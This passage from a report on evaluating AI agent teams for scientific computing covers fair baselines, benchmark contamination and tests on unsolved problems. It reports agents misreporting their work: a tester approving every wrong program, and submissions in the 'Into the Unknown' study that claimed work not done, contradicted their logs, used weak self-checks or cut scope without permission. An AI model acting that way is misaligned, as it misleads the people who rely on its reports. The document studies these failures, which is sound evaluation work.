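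They set two rules for a fair comparison. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and the standard method must be an efficient one for that equation. The metal bar shows why the first rule is necessary. Using ten intervals instead of twenty means half as many grid points and a quarter as many time steps, so the program does about an eighth of the work. Without the rule, the same program could be reported as about eight times faster just because it used a coarser grid and longer time steps.

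McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles using stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the network in seven. They also found signs that researchers were leaving negative results unpublished. Only four of the 82 articles they reviewed reported that the network had done worse.

*Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) repeats the finding and asks researchers to report failures as well as successes. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a neural solver with three random starts and 95% intervals. The mean squared errors were 2 to 40 times higher than the original ones on every non-trivial problem, and the solver was never faster overall when training time was included. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026), on the computer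 design of structures, proposes changing one thing at a time: rerunning the published classical code locally, then improving its implementation, then requiring equal quality. The change in the speed ratio at each stage shows where the original advantage came from.

Agent teams write ordinary numerical programs, so the same rules apply to their code. An evaluator should compare a team's solver with an established one set to reach the same error, and include the model's tokens and failed attempts in the team's total cost.

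### A results table for one team

FEM-Bench provides real figures for most of what a results table should contain. It scores each program only as right or wrong, so the entry for numerical error uses the metal bar example instead.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra codes, Claude Fable 5.1 tests, in the two-agent version of SimpleAgent |
| Limits | 2 million tokens and two hours per trial; no internet access |
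| Problems | All 17 tasks, five trials each |
| Numerical error | For the bar: midpoint 37.24 ± 0.03 degrees (three grids, safety factor 1.25) |
| Failure rate | 6 of 85 (7.1%); 95% interval about 2% to 23%, allowing for repeated tasks |
| Pass@3 and Pass^3 | 97.6% and 88.8%; standard error of Pass^3 about 8 points |
| Where it failed | Specht shape functions (4 of 5 trials); plate bending with no helper functions (2 of 5) |
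| Unfinished runs | None |
| False success reports | 6 of 85 approved programs were wrong; the tester approved all 6 wrong programs |
| Cost | $65.72 in total; 77 cents per trial, 83 cents per correct program |
| Date | November 2026 |

The table entry for a full benchmark should give the numerical error for each problem, the median and largest errors, and the accuracy of the reference solution. The ± in the bar's entry covers only error from the grid, so the table should also list who checked the equations against the request. Every interval here comes from the 17 success counts that Hamdi and colleagues published, so a reader who prefers another method can recalculate the intervals.

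## Whether scores on solved problems predict performance on unsolved ones

Every score in a results table comes from problems with known answers, but people mostly want agent teams for problems whose answers aren't known. A team could pass all 17 FEM-Bench tasks and still get an engineer's new plate problem wrong.

There is still a good case for relying on scores on solved problems. Evaluators can measure the error directly only when they know the answer, and if a team fails on a textbook heat problem, they have no reason to trust it on a new one. Numerical programs also apply to a range of problems. A correct heat solver works for any diffusivity within its stability limit, so good results over many diffusivities are evidence that the team's solver will work for the next one.

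Scores on solved problems may not predict performance on unsolved ones, because a team can succeed on solved problems in ways that won't help it later. The answer may be in the model's training data or on the web. The problem is often smooth and fully specified, and a standard method is already known to work on it. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, describes a dilemma in which known problems may test only retrieval and unknown problems may have no answer to check against. Abram adds that a good agent should look up a solution if one exists. Retrieval is useful to the user, but it makes the score unreliable as a predictor of performance on unsolved problems.

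### How much recall can inflate a score

The clearest measurement comes from mathematics. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave seven agents 40 problems that people or AI systems had solved during 2026 and 10 that were still open. Each attempt had a limit of three hours, and two independent proof-checking programs had to accept the proof. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best agent, solved 7 of the 40 without outside sources and 27 with live web access. Across all agents, 181 attempts with web access succeeded, and in 167 of them the agent had fetched a published solution. No agent solved an open problem unaided.

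Using only problems solved after a model's training data ends doesn't fully rule out that the model has absorbed their solutions. The 40 problems came from a larger set of 110 solved problems, and in 55 of those the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A newer model from the same developer may have absorbed that solution, so Yao and colleagues also report scores that exclude problems credited to the developer's own AI systems, which leaves 15 of the 40 for OpenAI's models. The 55 cases are also strong evidence that AI systems can solve open problems, at least where a program can check the proof, but no such program exists for a new simulation.

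Reference material also affects scores in simulation. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the 110 basic cases of FoamBench, a benchmark for the fluid-flow program OpenFOAM. It solved 89 cases without tutorials, 102 when it could open them and 106 when it had to read the relevant one. Engineers use tutorials too, so this isn't cheating, but the 17 additional successes depended on a similar worked case, which an unsolved problem may not have. On a benchmark for a different simulator, required reading raised the number of solved cases only from 22 to 25 of 45.

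Recall is difficult to detect after the fact. Ding and colleagues describe the tests for whether a model has memorised a benchmark as noisy and contested. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts leaks from web searches into three levels: a search result that reveals the benchmark's name, a page containing the source from which someone wrote the question, and a page with both the question and its answer. A log of search results and visited pages would reveal all three, but not what the model learned in training.

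### Fresh, blinded and restricted tests

Evaluators can make recall less useful by generating new problems. Cai and colleagues score each solver on hidden cases that vary the grid, output times, physical parameters and starting conditions. For the metal bar, an evaluator could choose a diffusivity of 0.73 and a starting temperature made of three sine waves after the team submits its program. Remembering that the midpoint reaches 37.27 degrees would not help the team, though remembering a good numerical method still would, and the test should allow that.

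However, changing the numbers in a problem doesn't make it a new kind of problem. Abram suggests adding unusual constraints to familiar problems, or constructing a problem around a planted answer and disguising it. Abram also suggests raising a difficulty parameter step by step and plotting where performance breaks down. This plot is more informative than an average score, provided the target problem lies within the tested range.

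Working scientists can supply problems that the system's developers have never seen, as they did for the Judge Agent's 72 outside tasks. If the scientists have published the solutions, the agents may still have had access to them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) avoids this by taking questions from unpublished papers, and the original authors grade the agents' work. The study covers only two such papers, because experts' time is scarce.

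Cases that need new geometry are a harder test than cases that only change coefficients. *EasyFoam* (2026) criticises existing OpenFOAM evaluations for relying mostly on tutorial-level cases. Besides its basic set, FoamBench has 16 advanced cases, which *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) divides into nine close variants of tutorials and seven flows around obstacles that need new shapes and meshes. On the four obstacle flows tested, MiniMax M2.1 consistently failed to build the geometry and mesh, while GPT-5.2 completed the simulations. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) reports that the system Foam-Agent produced cases that ran 88.2% of the time on the basic set and 62.5% on the advanced set. Because the advanced set has only 16 cases, the true rate there could be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

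Evaluators can also restrict what agents may read, as *PDEAgent-Bench* does by hiding its reference solutions. Abram recommends running the same test with and without web search. If the score barely changes without search, the benchmark doesn't depend on retrieval, but if it falls to nearly zero, the benchmark tests little besides retrieval. A small drop doesn't rule out memorization, though, because agents may still recall solutions from their training data.

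### Repairs inside production code

*AInsteinBench* is closer to everyday scientific work. Its 244 tasks come from six established codes, including PySCF for quantum chemistry, OpenMM for molecular dynamics and the Einstein Toolkit for simulating black holes. An agent has to fix a real bug or rebuild a missing module, and pass tests that human experts have reviewed.

The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 44.0% of the tasks: 59.3% of the easy ones and 30.2% of the hard ones. Its score ranged from 19.6% in a chemistry library to 67.6% in quantum computing, so its average is a poor guide to performance in either area. Newer models would do better than these 2025 ones, but the kinds of mistake are still instructive. The best models found the files that needed changing in over 70% of tasks, so many failures came after that step. One proposed repair failed to conserve the number of electrons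 when that number was odd. A black-hole task required changes to only two lines, to correct a wrong limit and add a missing absolute value.

Such a benchmark tests skills that work on a small solver doesn't require, such as keeping a change consistent across several files. But its problems are already solved, and most of the tasks come from fixes that maintainers had merged into public code, which a model could have seen in training. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that need long simulations or large parallel computers, as many unsolved problems do.

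### *Into the Unknown*

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test on unsolved problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 projects that follow up on their own papers and that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. One project is to extend a neural PDE solver to work across different coefficients, initial conditions and boundary conditions. Another is to find the point at which a standard plasma theory stops predicting the results of detailed simulations.

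Because there was no reference answer, the researchers had each scientist state in advance what a successful follow-up would have to establish. A language model drafted the detailed grading items, and the scientists made 112 corrections to the drafts and task descriptions. The agents saw all the conditions and received the original paper, its code and data, internet access and substantial computing power. They had no time limit and up to five rounds to improve their work. Nine agents each submitted a paper, code and logs for all 15 projects, for 135 submissions.

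A submission had to pass three gates:

1. Integrity: the paper reports only work the agent did, and its numbers agree with the logs.
2. Completeness: the required files and records are there.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the first gate, one of those also passed the second, and none passed the third. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions satisfied every item at each gate. The numbers in brackets count submissions that satisfied at least 90% of the items.

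| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Each of the other four | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The most common integrity failures were papers that didn't match their code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the logs (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Missing or inadequate records affected 128 submissions, which is partly a bookkeeping problem. But 120 departed from the required method, 104 had inadequate analysis and 83 missed the scientist's targets.

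Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions to find out why. In 58, the agent had accepted weak checks of its own work. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings but left them out at one. It then checked for completion against the list of runs it had launched instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four were missing. In 34 submissions, the agent noticed a shortfall and reported it instead of trying to fix it, and in 21 it reduced the scope without permission. For a given agent, the time spent on a project had no clear relation to the score.

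The zero is partly a result of strict grading. If a project had 20 conditions and an agent met each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 in only 3% of attempts. Still, only 12 of the 135 submissions met at least 90% of the sufficiency items, so most would fail even under a slightly looser rule.

The grading has weaknesses too. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-scoring agent, but the experts who checked its judgments reviewed papers from three other agents, not its own. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. It agreed with only about two-thirds of the criticisms it covered about quality and impact. We also can't tell from this comparison how often the judge rejected work that an expert would have accepted.

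GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on Terminal-Bench Science, where the contributing scientists had already run every workflow. The gap between that score and this zero doesn't measure the effect of a problem being unsolved, because the two benchmarks also differ in length, grading and required output. Lee and colleagues could separate these causes by giving the agents follow-up projects that scientists had finished but not published, and grading the results under the same rules.

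### Right results with wrong explanations

A team can also solve one case correctly but draw a general conclusion that fails in the next case. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) studied this with Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter. Coding agents had to find out whether the arrival times of light at a detector buried in ice could distinguish muons from electrons.

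A good measure is the share of an event's photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first. A muon sends a sharp front of light towards the detector, so its share is higher. Three agents instead counted the photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's own duration:

| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share within 1 ns of the first photon | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |
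| Share in the first 20–25% of the event | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The agents' measure separated the particles well at 10 metres, but their data show the opposite of their explanation that electrons produce the sharper front. Electron events had about eight times as many photons, and a few late photons lengthened the event so that most of the others fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons per event, the difference disappeared.

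Eulig found that 7 of 28 runs produced a result that looked right but had a wrong explanation. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted that electrons' arrival times would always be more spread out than muons', although its own results at 20 and 25 metres showed the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the formula for a sound measure correctly in all five runs when given the formula and the physics behind it, but found a sound measure in none of five runs when given only the open question. Its success at carrying out a known analysis therefore did little to predict whether it could find one. The study covers one simulation, and Eulig alone classified the runs.

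Eulig proposes a check that needs no answer key. The evaluator works out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then runs that case. For the metal bar, suppose an agent tests a time step of 0.004 on ten intervals and concludes that this step is always stable. The ratio $\alpha\,\Delta t/\Delta x^2$ is 0.4 on ten intervals but 1.6 on twenty, where errors grow without limit, so one run on twenty intervals would refute the claim. The check caught four of Eulig's seven cases, and the other three required knowing the right measure. Eulig designed the check after classifying the runs, and passing it doesn't prove an explanation correct.

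### Evidence that would show transfer

The direct test is to score teams on solved problems, have them attempt unsolved ones, and compare the scores with which of their answers independent researchers later confirm. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) includes problems that have no authoritative answer at the start and whose answers are judged as outside evidence arrives. Nobody appears to have made the full comparison for agent teams in scientific computing.

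Checking answers to unsolved problems should be easier in scientific computing than in most fields, because "unsolved" often means only that nobody has paid for the calculation. Evaluators could seal the teams' answers and error limits, then commission a finer computation from a group that hasn't seen them and uses a different method. A panel of language models is a poor substitute. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) used model judges to grade attempts at 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and cautions that the judges may make the same errors and that experts still need to review the results.

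Evaluators would have to fix the list of problems in advance and keep the unsettled ones in the count. Suppose a team submits 60 answers and later work settles 30 of them, confirming 24. The team is right on 80% of the settled problems, which may well be the easier ones, but its accuracy over all 60 could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

Scores on solved problems could also rank teams correctly but overstate how often their new answers are right. Suppose one team scores 90% on solved problems and another scores 70%, and later work confirms 60% of the first team's new answers and 40% of the second's. A researcher could use the scores to choose the better team, but would trust its answers too much by expecting 90% of them to be right.

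### Control problems beside an unsolved target

A user with one unsolved problem can't wait for such a study, but can run solved problems close to the target alongside it. Suppose the target is the steady temperature of an irregular machine part whose conductivity rises with temperature as $k = 1 + u$. The user could add these controls:

- A straight bar with constant conductivity and end temperatures of 0 and 1. The exact solution is $u = x$.
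- The same bar with $k = 1 + u$. The exact solution is $u = \sqrt{1+3x} - 1$, which gives 0.581 at the midpoint.
- The real part, with $k = 1 + u$ and a manufactured solution.

A program that ignores the change in conductivity gives 0.5 at the midpoint of both bars, so it passes the first control and fails the second by 14%. Controls therefore have to include whatever makes the target problem difficult. These three controls would still not detect an error at a sharp inner corner, because the manufactured solution is smooth.

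The same submitted program should solve the controls and the target, with only the input data changed. If the user also wants to test how the team sets up a problem, each case needs its own conversation so that nothing carries over. All the runs should take place in the same session, because an earlier control may have tested a different model. They should also use the same model version, harness and computer, without labels showing which case is the target.

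Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, similarly tests an AI that evaluates chemistry results by giving it a verified case and versions of that case with a deliberate error. In a small trial, ChatGPT found three of five errors when asked neutrally, and the other two after the user said a teaching assistant suspected a mistake. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct case. Researchers could check a team's tester the same way, by giving it a correct solver and one that uses half the requested diffusivity.

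How much the controls are worth depends on whether faults in the target would also show up in them. Suppose 60% of a team's answers to such targets are correct, and the controls pass in 95% of the runs where the target is correct. If they also pass in 40% of the runs where it is wrong, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{controls pass}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.4} \approx 78\%.$$

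If a control failed, the chance that the target is right would fall to 11%. But if the controls lack what makes the target difficult, they pass just as often when the target is wrong as when it is right, so the chance stays at 60% however many easy controls are added.
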